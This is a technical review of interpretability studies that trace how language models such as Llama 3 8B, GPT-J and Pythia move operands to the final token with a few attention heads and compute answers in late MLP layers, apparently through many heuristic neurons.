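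Stolfo and colleagues then examined layer 19 in more detail because it had the largest late MLP effect in all these tasks. They patched each of the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP's output separately and ranked them by effect. These dimensions, which they call neurons, are the numbers that the MLP writes to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden units. For each pair of tasks, they counted how many of the top 400 dimensions the two tasks shared. Two random rankings would share 9.8% of their top 400 on average.

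| Tasks compared | Overlap in the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% |

Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words rely on many of the same dimensions, while arithmetic and factual recall share no more than expected by chance. Retrieval's overlap with arithmetic is in between, perhaps because its answer is also a number. The comparison used only numbers up to 20. It also ignores how large each effect is, so two tasks could share the few dimensions that matter most and still have a low overlap.

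### What changes when a model learns harder questions

Pythia 2.8B correctly answered only 0.9% of questions with three operands, such as "What is the difference between 20 and the ratio between 12 and 4?" Apart from the early-layer MLPs at the operands, the only MLP that mattered on these questions was the one in the last layer, at the final token.

Fine-tuning Pythia on 29,000 such questions, none of which appeared in the later tests, raised its accuracy to 39.7%. A site also appeared in the middle-to-late MLPs at the final token, much like the one for two operands, and the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. The site appeared along with the ability, which supports the idea that the site does the calculation, although fine-tuning changes many things in a model at once.

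The same-result control is less conclusive here. It lowered the share in the fine-tuned model from 24.7% to 13.6%, a little under half, whereas it lowered Pythia's share for two operands by almost nine-tenths. This may be because questions with the same final result can have different intermediate results. Both (2 + 3) × 4 and (7 + 3) × 2 equal 20, but a model that computes the parentheses first gets intermediate results of 5 and 10, respectively. An MLP that computes this intermediate result would still have an effect in the control. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

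Later evidence suggests that MLPs do produce such numbers. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applies the logit lens to multi-step sums in LLaMA 3.2-3B. For 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, the intermediate result became the top token somewhere in layers 16 to 27. In each case, it did so only after the layer's MLP had written its output. Since the lens detects numbers only in the form the model uses for output, the model may have computed some of these results earlier.

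A model can also move the operands to the final token and still get the sum wrong. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports this in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The paper suggests that the model may fail because its attention and MLP layers show no clear division of labour. Before fine-tuning, Pythia likewise lacked the late MLP site on three-operand questions.

### Newer models

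*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for the transfer in newer models with a similar procedure. The two prompts in each pair differed in only one operand, as in 347 + 231 and 347 + 512. Because the first operand is shared, patching an attention output that carries 512 into the first prompt can change the whole answer from 578 to 859. In each model, patching attention in one or a few layers greatly raised the probability of the other prompt's answer.

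| Model | Layers in the model | Where operands reach the final token | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (Stolfo and colleagues) | 28 | 11–18, peak at 13 | 0.39–0.64, peak at 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15–16 | 0.47–0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 17–19 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 28 | 0.67 |

Four of the five models move the operands near the middle of their depth. The two Llama 3 models do so at almost the same relative depth, although one has 48 more layers than the other. Gemma moves the operands later. It is also the only model in the table that splits numbers into single digits, so at the "=" it has to predict only the first digit of the answer. With just one such model, we cannot tell whether tokenization explains the difference.

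Other evidence on Llama 3 8B agrees with these placements. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found that control over the answer passes to the final token around layer 16 or 17, after which the model hardly needs attention. Baeumel and colleagues could change individual digits of the answer by patching MLP neurons from layer 15 or 16 to layer 24, and extending the patch to layer 28 made no significant difference. Layer 24 is at a relative depth of 0.75, close to the MLP peak in GPT-J.

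### Which heads move the operands, and how the MLPs use them

Stolfo and colleagues patched the attention of a whole layer at once, so they could not identify the heads responsible. Later researchers identified such heads in the same or closely related models.

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 5% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B have a substantial direct effect on the answer. Most of these are in layers 12 to 17, and at the final token they attend mainly to the operands or to the operator. MLPs have almost no direct effect before layer 17 but a clear one after it. The comparison prompts used for patching replaced the operation word with an irrelevant one, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to", so the results show which components affect whether the model calculates at all, rather than which numbers it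 uses.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the inputs and outputs of each MLP with the model's output vectors for the numbers involved, which requires no patching. The inputs became much more similar to the operands in layers 12 to 17, then gradually less similar. From layer 17 on, the MLPs moved the residual stream towards the correct answer and away from other numbers. Stolfo and colleagues inferred the same order of events from patching, though similarity alone cannot show that the model uses the information.

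Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, zeroed the parameters of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads, one head at a time. The intact model's accuracy on two-digit arithmetic was 74.8%, and only three heads lowered it by 10 points or more when removed. These heads are in layers 14, 15 and 17 and are somewhat specialized. Removing the one in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, while removing the one in layer 14 mainly harmed division.

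In GPT-J, one of the most important heads is in layer 13, where Stolfo and colleagues found the peak for attention. Removing it lowered accuracy on subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8% but hardly affected addition. Two of the other important heads are in layers 0 and 7, well before the transfer site. Yu and Ananiadou disabled each head at every position in the prompt, not only at the final token, so these early heads may help represent the numbers before the model moves them.

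Stolfo and colleagues also did not explain how the late MLPs compute 32 from 25 and 7. They replaced either a layer's whole output or one dimension of it, which can locate information about the result but cannot explain how the neurons inside the layer produce it. Later studies have proposed two mechanisms, one based on many simple numerical rules and the other on periodic features.

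## How few layers and attention heads does the operand transfer need?

Patching shows which attention layers carry operand information, but not how much attention a model can lose before its answers get worse. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching off as much communication between positions as they could while keeping the answers right. They call what remains the All-for-One subgraph. In Llama 3 8B, the final token needs to attend to the operands in only two of the model's 32 layers, layers 15 and 16.

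The experiments mainly used sums of three numbers, such as "25 + 7 + 13 =", with operands from 0 to 100, so that every operand and answer was a single token. A third operand creates an intermediate result, here 32, which the model could compute at an earlier position and then move to the "=".

### Hiding the other numbers from each token

The first tool tests how many layers the tokens can go through without information about one another's values. Ordinary mean ablation is too blunt for this, because averaging the vector at "7" over many sums would erase the 7 as well. Context-aware mean ablation keeps the token and averages over the rest of the prompt:

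$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L_{\text{wait}})} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}' \sim \mathbb{P}(\mathbf{x}\mid x_t)}\big[m(\mathbf{x}', t, L_{\text{wait}})\big]$$

Here $m(\mathbf{x}', t, L_{\text{wait}})$ is the vector at position $t$ after the first $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers have processed prompt $\mathbf{x}'$. The average runs over prompts of the same form with token $x_t$ at that position.

For the prompt "25 + 7 + 13 =" with $L_{\text{wait}}$ set to 15, the researchers replace the vector at "7" with an average. To compute it, they run layers 0 to 14 on prompts that begin "81 + 7", "4 + 7", "56 + 7" and so on, and average the vectors at "7". The third operand doesn't affect these vectors, because "7" cannot attend to later tokens. The average can still represent 7 as the second operand of a sum, because 7 is the second operand in every prompt used. But it doesn't depend on the first operand of the original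 prompt, so it contains neither 25 nor the partial sum 32.

The average covers both earlier operands at "13" and all three operands at "=", so the final token enters layer 15 without any information about the numbers. The vector at "25" doesn't change, because only a start-of-text marker comes before it.

The operators (+ or −) stay fixed in these averages, so the method tests when the numbers have to reach the "=", but not when the operators do.

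### Limiting what each position can read

The second tool, attention-based peeking, restricts which positions a token can attend to in any chosen layer. Setting a head's score for a position to minus infinity before the softmax makes the attention weight exactly zero, so the head gets no information from that position. The researchers let a position attend either to everything before it or only to itself. They always left the start-of-text marker available, because heads often put much of their weight on it and blocking it ruined the model's performance.

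They built the subgraph for Llama 3 8B in three steps:

1. They hid the other numbers from each token for the first $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers and ran the rest of the model normally. Performance stayed high up to $L_{\text{wait}} = 15$ and collapsed at 16.
2. From layer 15 on, they stopped every position except the final one from reading any other. Performance did not drop.
3. They then took away the final token's access to the other positions, starting from the last layer and working backwards. Performance stayed high as long as it could read them in layers 15 and 16.

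The tokens can thus do without one another's values through layer 14, and from layer 17 to layer 31 the final token works alone. (The paper speaks of 14 waiting layers at one point, but layers 0 to 14 make 15.)

The table gives each model's accuracy and the subgraph's faithfulness, defined here as the share of the full model's correct answers that the subgraph also gets right.

| Task | Llama 3 8B accuracy | Subgraph faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Subgraph faithfulness |
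|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The only very low figure is for A − B + C in Llama 3 8B, which rarely solves that task even when intact. The same subgraph works well in Llama 3.1 8B, which does solve the task. Among the other tasks, multiplication loses the most.

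Surprisingly, faithfulness is lower for A + B than for A + B + C. The prompt format may be the cause, since the two-operand prompts had no spaces between tokens. When the researchers wrote the same additions as "The sum of 25 and 7 is", faithfulness rose from 85.4% to 100%.

### What the early layers still have to do

Fifteen layers of waiting might suggest that the early layers do nothing. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of making the tokens wait, and each gave a faithfulness of zero:

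- copying each token's input embedding straight to layer 15
- averaging over prompts in which the other tokens were random
- letting each position read only itself and the start-of-text marker in the early layers
- running each token through the early layers on its own, after a start-of-text marker

The researchers think that copied embeddings and random contexts give layer 15 vectors unlike those it normally receives. They also think that isolating the tokens leaves out background processing, such as recognizing that the prompt is a sum. The early layers do seem to need context, since the subgraph performed worse when positions other than the last could attend only to themselves starting at layer 6 or earlier.

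The answer therefore depends on the choice of ablation. In the early layers, a token needs information from its neighbours about the form of the problem, but it doesn't need the particular numbers until later. Isolating the tokens blocks both kinds of information, so that ablation alone would show that tokens must exchange information from the start without showing which kind they need.

### A few heads, each reading one operand

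Layers 15 and 16 contain 64 attention heads in total. To see how many the transfer needs, the researchers removed one head at a time, always the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. They did this in the subgraph and again in the full model. The table shows the results for A + B + C.

| Heads left in layers 15 and 16 | Subgraph accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (15.3, 15.13, 15.31, 16.1, 16.21) | 95.5% | 98.8% |
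| 4, after removing 15.31 | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| 3, after removing 16.1 | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| 2, after removing 15.13 | 8.5% | 6.6% |

For A + B − C, eight heads kept the subgraph at 95.0%, and six kept the full model at 98.6%.

At the final token, each of the three remaining heads attends to a different operand: head 16.21 to the first, 15.13 to the second and 15.3 to the third. The heads are split across layers 15 and 16, which may explain why the model needs two transfer layers.

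*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already identified two of these heads, 15.13 and 16.21. It found that they and head 2.2 matter in Llama 3 8B for all four operations on two operands. Each head attends from the final token to one earlier position, and together they cover both operands and the operator. If 15.13 and 16.21 also attend to the operands in these two-operand problems, head 2.2 must attend to the operator. Information about the operation would then reach the "=" many layers before the operands do, and context-aware mean ablation would not reveal this.

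An attention head that always looks at the same operand doesn't necessarily copy all of it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into smaller units and finds a group that is active on simple arithmetic. Each unit fetches only certain operands, which it selects by several unrelated rules. The transfer may therefore partly sort the numbers before the MLPs receive them.

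Zhang and colleagues found that patching the strongest of the few important heads in LLaMA2-7B, 12.22, lowered the logit of the right answer by 14%. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attend to the operands, while 11.8 and 14.2 attend to operators and to words such as "plus". Mean-ablating heads in order of importance lowered accuracy by about 70%, whereas ablating heads in random order lowered it by no more than about 2%.

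The same heads matter outside the templates used to find them. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, removing them lowered the model's accuracy from 34.7% to 11.8%. Zhang and colleagues also trained only the 32 most important of the model's 1,024 heads on mathematical problems. This raised accuracy on SVAMP to 55.8%, compared with 50.3% after training the whole model. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 46% when only those heads were trained but fell to 40.5% when the whole model was. The training result shows that adjusting these heads is a good way to improve the model, but removing them gives better evidence of what they did before training.

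### Does the unmodified model work the same way?

The subgraph shows that two layers of transfer can be enough. The unmodified model might still do more, such as computing 32 at an early position and using it alongside the operands. Blocking that route would not show whether the unmodified model normally uses it.

Mamidanna and colleagues therefore ran tests on the full model. One was the head removals described above, where every head that was important in the full model had also been important in the subgraph. In another, they let the final token read only itself and the start-of-text marker in a single layer, and left the rest of the model intact. Performance dropped sharply on every task when they did this in layer 15, and on all but two tasks when they did it in layer 16. The logit lens also gave similar results for the subgraph and the full model, with the right answer appearing clearly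 around layer 24 in both.

Blocking layer 13 in the full model hurts A − B + C and A − B − C, yet the subgraph solves A − B − C almost perfectly even though its final token reads no numbers at that layer. The researchers leave this discrepancy unexplained. Layer 13 may deliver information about the operators, such as the position of the minus sign, which context-aware mean ablation would preserve but blocking attention would remove.

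Later work on the unmodified Llama 3 8B supports the end point of the transfer. Yan gave the model sums of two numbers below 1,000 and switched off attention completely, at every position, from a chosen layer to the last. Starting at layer 16 reduced accuracy to about 0%, while starting at layer 17 left at least 99.9%. (Yan defines layer numbers as starting from 1, so these are layers 17 and 18 in the paper.)

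Yan's patching results fit less well with a transfer that begins in layer 15. Just before layer 16, replacing the vectors at every position except the last with those from another sum still made the model give the other sum's answer about 99% of the time. If one operand had already reached the "=" by then, the model should have mixed operands from the two sums. Layer 16 may read that operand again, or the difference in prompts may matter.

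In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) traced the most important connections back from the output. They found that on three-operand problems in Llama 3.1 8B, the operands move to the final "=" in layers 14 to 16. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* also finds the operands arriving at the final token, using the logit lens. They become the top prediction there directly after attention in 45% to 49% of queries, and never directly after an MLP.

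There is good evidence that Llama 3 8B normally relies on this brief transfer. The evidence that it does nothing else with the numbers earlier is weaker, because redundant work would have little effect on the results of these tests.

### Other models and other prompts

GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B have no such short window. Both models do poorly with three operands, so the researchers tested them on two.

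| Model | Transfer layers | Relative depth | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 9–15 of 32 | 0.28–0.47 | 62.0% | 55.1% | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 9–16 of 28 | 0.32–0.57 | 64.7% | 50.6% | 79.4% | 44.0% |

The percentages are faithfulness scores. The transfer starts earlier than in Llama and takes seven or eight layers, and even then the subgraph often keeps only half to two-thirds of the correct answers. No sharp boundary separates the settings that work from those that fail. GPT-J's window includes layer 13, where Stolfo and colleagues found the peak for attention, so the two methods point to the same region.

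Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these older models transfer information less efficiently. The models are also much worse at the task. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J gets 55.9% of additions right and Pythia 13.1% of multiplications. Faithfulness counts only problems that the full model solves, so Pythia's 78.0% faithfulness on multiplication comes from a small and perhaps unusually easy set of problems.

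Even in Llama 3 8B, the two-layer window works only for some kinds of prompt. The subgraph handles plain questions about a sum or difference almost perfectly. But its faithfulness is 0.5% on prompts like "John has 25 cookies. Jane has 7 cookies. Together they have" and 0.1% on short Python programs that add two variables. The full model solves at least 99.8% of the prompts of each kind.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a shared arithmetic circuit for symbols, code and word problems in three Llama models, so the late layers probably aren't the obstacle. The heads that Zhang and colleagues found are also necessary for many word problems. Such prompts seem more likely to require extra communication between tokens before the transfer.

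### No partial sum on the way

The subgraph does all its addition at the final token. In "25 + 7 + 13 =", it cannot add 25 and 7 at the position of the "7" and send 32 onwards, because that position has no information about the 25 through layer 14 and cannot receive any afterwards. The subgraph still reproduces 99.5% of the model's correct answers.

Transformers appear to handle questions that combine two facts differently. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They inserted vectors from inside the model into a separate prompt that made the model describe them in words. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the vector at the position of "Imagine" yielded the intermediate answer ("John Lennon") in 46% of cases, first appearing at layer 8.9 on average. The vector at the final token yielded the final answer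 ("Yoko Ono") in 74% of cases, first appearing at layer 13.5 on average. The model seems to find the intermediate answer early, at the "Imagine" position, and then move it.

These are different experiments, and decoding an intermediate answer does not prove that the model uses it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used interventions to test both kinds of question in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The arithmetic problems had two steps, as in finding a when a = 4 + b and b = 3 + 2. Merin paired each problem with another that had the same answer but a different value of b, such as a = 5 + b and b = 2 + 2. Merin then took the second problem's vectors and substituted them into the first, in every layer, at the five positions between the equation for b and the position just before the answer. If those positions carried b, the model should now compute 4 + 4 = 8 instead of 9, the answer to both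 original problems.

This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the vectors at the operand that differed produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of them. So the answer depends on the operands at their own positions, and the model does not pass the sub-answer along by itself. When Merin repeated the test with pairs that had different answers, the patch produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly through the "=". The model may therefore carry a little information about the answer, or about b together with the other number.

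In the factual test, Qwen was asked to name the capital of the country that a given city is in. Merin changed only the part of the vector at the city's name that encodes the country, so that it encoded a different one, and Qwen named that country's capital in 79% of cases. Qwen therefore uses an intermediate result at an earlier position when recalling facts, but hardly at all when adding small numbers. The arithmetic problems contained only single digits, and Merin does not generalize from them.

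Qwen's operands continue to matter until layer 23 of 28, much later than in Llama 3 8B. Gemma 2 9B also moves its operands late. Qwen and Gemma both split numbers into digits, which may explain the delay, but Merin's use of two-step problems could also be a reason.

Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training explains the missing partial sums. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position, which may leave little capacity for results used only at later positions. That cannot be the full explanation, because models trained the same way look up John Lennon at the song title "Imagine". The difference may be that knowing the performer often helps to predict the words right after a song's title, while knowing 32 seldom helps to predict what follows "25 + 7", but nobody has tested this.

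A model may compute 32 as an intermediate step without computing it at an earlier token position. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, examined expressions with several operators and parentheses, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. They could decode the operands at the operands' own positions, but intermediate and final results only at the final token, from about layer 31 on. For some types of expression, the intermediate result became harder to decode there as the final result became easier to decode, which suggests that later MLPs converted the intermediate result into the final one. In these cases the model works step by step through successive layers at the "=", rather than from one token to the next.

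## Do the late layers compute answers with a collection of simple rules?

By layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, both operands have reached the final token, and the remaining MLP layers have to turn them into an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov examined these layers neuron by neuron. They concluded that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method for arithmetic. The bag consists of many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it.

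### The circuit and the probe

The team studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", with operands from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Division ignored the remainder. The team left out solved examples because they might have brought in components unrelated to arithmetic, and searched for the circuit only on prompts that the model answered correctly. This selection matters much more for Pythia and GPT-J, which average 43% and 37% accuracy and get only 4% and 9% of subtractions right, than for Llama 3 8B, which averages 95%.

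The circuit in Llama 3 8B contains all the MLP layers but few attention heads, with six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads belong to the circuit for every operation: the operand heads 15.13 and 16.21, and head 2.2, which attends to the operator. The team also blocked all earlier attention into the positions these heads read, and the circuit worked as well as before. Each of the three heads therefore seems to deliver information about one token, not a partial result. This test is probably much milder than the one by Mamidanna and colleagues, which isolated every token at once.

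With everything else mean-ablated, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. To measure faithfulness, the team divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescaled the ratio so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. Faithfulness is therefore different from the share of prompts answered correctly. If the right answer, 158, had a logit of 19 and 157 had a logit of 20, the ratio before rescaling would be 0.95, but the model would give the wrong answer.

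Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer and position to find where the answer becomes readable. The probes were accurate only at the final token, starting at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, 39 of 80 in Llama 3 70B, 14 of 32 in Pythia and 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

The probe alone is weak evidence that the model has computed a result, because head 16.21 also delivers the first operand at layer 16, and a linear probe can add two numbers that the model has not yet combined. But the team trained the probes on all the correctly answered prompts, and no single linear formula gives both sums and differences, so the probes probably relied on some computation the model had already done. The answer becomes clear in the logit lens only around layer 24, so the late MLPs between those layers may be building it up or converting it to output form.

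### How small increases add up to 158

As in GPT-2 small, each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the prompt. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates several of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another neuron in layer 24 does the same for results that end in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178 over all other numbers. A neuron for results with a 5 in the tens place, a kind the team found for addition, would single out 158.

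Suppose that each of these neurons raises the logits of matching numbers by 1:

| Pattern in the result | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a 5 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only the total across the rows picks out 158. Because the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, a lead of 1 over 168 makes 158 about 2.7 times as likely. Ten more neurons that each added 0.5 to that lead would multiply the ratio by almost 150. Real neurons contribute unequal amounts, and their patterns have blurred edges, which is one reason the model needs many of them.

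Nikankin and colleagues use the term "direct heuristics" for neurons like these, whose activation depends on both operands and whose output vectors raise plausible results. A direct heuristic for multiplication in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13. The ten numbers it raises most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13. In subtraction, a neuron in the same layer raises 0 when the two operands are equal.

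Indirect heuristics respond to one operand at a time. On "226 − 68 =", one such neuron is active because it responds to second operands that leave a remainder from 5 to 25 when divided by 50, and 68 leaves 18. This information about 68 alone does not favour any particular result, and the output vectors of indirect heuristics often do not promote any recognizable set of answers. The team thinks these heuristics supply features for later layers to use.

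Some of this sorting starts before attention moves the operands. At the operand positions, neurons in the first MLP layer respond to properties of the number, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8, and about 1% of that layer's neurons are enough for the circuit. Attention could therefore move numbers that the model has already partly classified, though the team did not trace individual features from the first layer to the late neurons.

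### How many neurons the model needs

The team patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer from 16 to 31 (roughly 1.5% of each layer, or 3,200 neurons for each operation) and mean-ablated the others in those layers.

According to the paper, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. The underlying measurement points to a smaller share. For each pair of operations, the team divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, and the average was 54%. If two sets of 3,200 neurons have $x$ in common, then

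$$\frac{x}{6400-x}=0.54$$

and $x$ is about 2,240. Two operations therefore share about 70% of their important neurons, and on average no more than about 30% can be unique to one operation.

Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction shared far fewer neurons in the same model. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished between single-digit sums, and the top 100 for the two operations overlapped by only 9% to 20%. The two results are compatible because a neuron can matter for both operations and still be most informative about digits in only one of them.

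### Matching neurons to rules

After inspecting many activation patterns, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule:

- an operand or the result lies in a certain range
- an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a certain number
- an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places
- the two operands are equal
- the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (for division only)

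An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, one rule is that the result lies between 150 and 180, which is true of about 5,100 of the roughly 90,600 additions with operands from 0 to 300. To test a neuron against this rule, the algorithm scored each addition by how much the neuron raised the logit of the right answer, calculated as the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that its output vector gives to that answer. It then took the 5,100 or so additions with the highest scores, and the neuron matched if at least 60% of them had a result in the range. For indirect heuristics, the score was the activation alone. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one.

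The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that ranked additions at random would overlap by about 6% with the rule for results between 150 and 180, but by about 50% with the rule "the first operand is even", because half of all additions satisfy it. A neuron also has many rules it could match, since the remainder rules alone include 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to either operand or to the result. The share of unimportant neurons that match some rule would be a useful baseline for the 91%.

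The team had no correct labels to calibrate against, so they chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand. They also acknowledge that people defined the rule types, so the labels may not match the distinctions the model makes. Some unclassified neurons affect the answer but show no pattern the team could recognize.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, checked part of this catalogue in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's answer. They then tested how well these contributions separated sums with a given final digit, such as 7, from the rest. For every final digit, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or better, where 0.5 is chance. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

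For divisors from 2 to 9, they found only one neuron sensitive to whether the sum was odd or even and one sensitive to whether it was divisible by 5. Both properties depend only on the last digit. No neuron detected divisibility by numbers such as 3 and 7 much better than chance, though Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue includes both. Such rules may still matter for other operations, as the neuron for multiples of 13 suggests, but they appear to play little part in adding small numbers.

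Automatically generated descriptions of these neurons rarely mentioned their role in arithmetic. For example, the description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years such as 2017. The neurons evidently respond to more than sums written in symbols, which fits because *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that arithmetic in symbols, text and code shares a circuit.

### What happens when the neurons are removed

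A neuron's label is based on its activations, which do not show whether the model needs the neuron for the prompts the label describes. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons that matched a given rule to zero. For each rule, they tested 100 prompts that fitted it and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. The table gives the average accuracy after removal.

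| Operation | Prompts that fit the rule | Other prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% | 30 |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% | 24 |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% | 9 |
| Division | 78% | 91% | 13 |

The paper reports that accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy also fell on the other prompts, so part of that drop is not specific to the rule. The labels predict the drop in accuracy well for addition but much less well for multiplication.

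The remaining accuracy could be explained by several rules supporting each answer. In the example of 226 − 68, removing the neuron for the tens digit would leave 158 tied with 168 and 178, and any other neuron that favoured 158 could break the tie. The team gives this explanation and adds that some neurons respond to only some of the prompts their rule covers. But a model with a second way of computing the answer would also retain some accuracy.

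A second experiment removed neurons for several rules at once. For each prompt, the team listed the rules that its operands and correct result satisfied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, accuracy fell far more than when the team removed the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. The effects were largest in the two Llama models.

The second experiment is stronger evidence that the neurons produce the answer together. It is less informative about how they do so, because the team used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove. Removing many neurons that raise the logit of 158 will lower that logit whether the neurons apply separate rules or carry out the last step of an orderly procedure.

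### Why some answers are wrong

If the model combines many rules, it could fail because too few of them apply to a problem, or because those that apply add too little to the right answer's logit. The team compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher for the prompts it answered correctly.

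This gives some support to the idea that the rules apply but raise the correct answer's logit too little. However, the difference was slight, and the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer doesn't include how much they raised the logits of other numbers. An answer is wrong whenever one of those logits is higher.

### When the heuristic neurons appear in training

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model first learns sums some other way and develops heuristic neurons later. They examined versions of Pythia 6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps between step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance, and step 143,000, the last. The share of the final model's heuristic neurons already present rose gradually. In each version, these neurons accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed, and the others gradually fell out of use.

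The team also repeated the removal experiment at every training checkpoint, and removing just 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time. On the project's website, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

That conclusion applies to the problems Pythia could solve after step 23,000. The experiment would miss a method that the model used earlier and then stopped using. The fully trained Pythia gets only 30% of additions right, and its 75% on division is inflated because half of the valid division prompts have the answer 0.

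### Separate rules or digit-by-digit circuits?

Baeumel and colleagues see more organization in the same layers, where they found three largely separate groups of neurons, sensitive to the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. When they gave the model 347 + 231 (578) but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 (773), the answer could become 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the model's top answer as intended in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group.

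They suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit circuits. For instance, a neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. If this holds generally, the rules are organized by which digit each one helps determine.

The evidence for this link comes from a small visual inspection of the highest-scoring neurons. The digit circuits also cover about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer on average, compared with 1.5% for the sets of heuristic neurons. Swapping so many activations can show that different groups of neurons affect different digits, but not that the few most important neurons work digit by digit.

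The digit circuits also don't follow the method taught in school, in which the units column passes its carry to the tens. When the new units digits should have carried a 1, as in 347 + 415, swapping the units group changed the last digit but usually did not raise the tens digit. The model can do sums that need carries, so it must handle them somewhere else.

### Is it neither an algorithm nor memorization?

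The abstract of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes the mechanism as "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The evidence supports the claim that it isn't memorization, if memorization means storing each sum separately. A neuron that responds to every result between 150 and 180 contributes to thousands of additions, and a model that stored each answer separately probably wouldn't have many such neurons.

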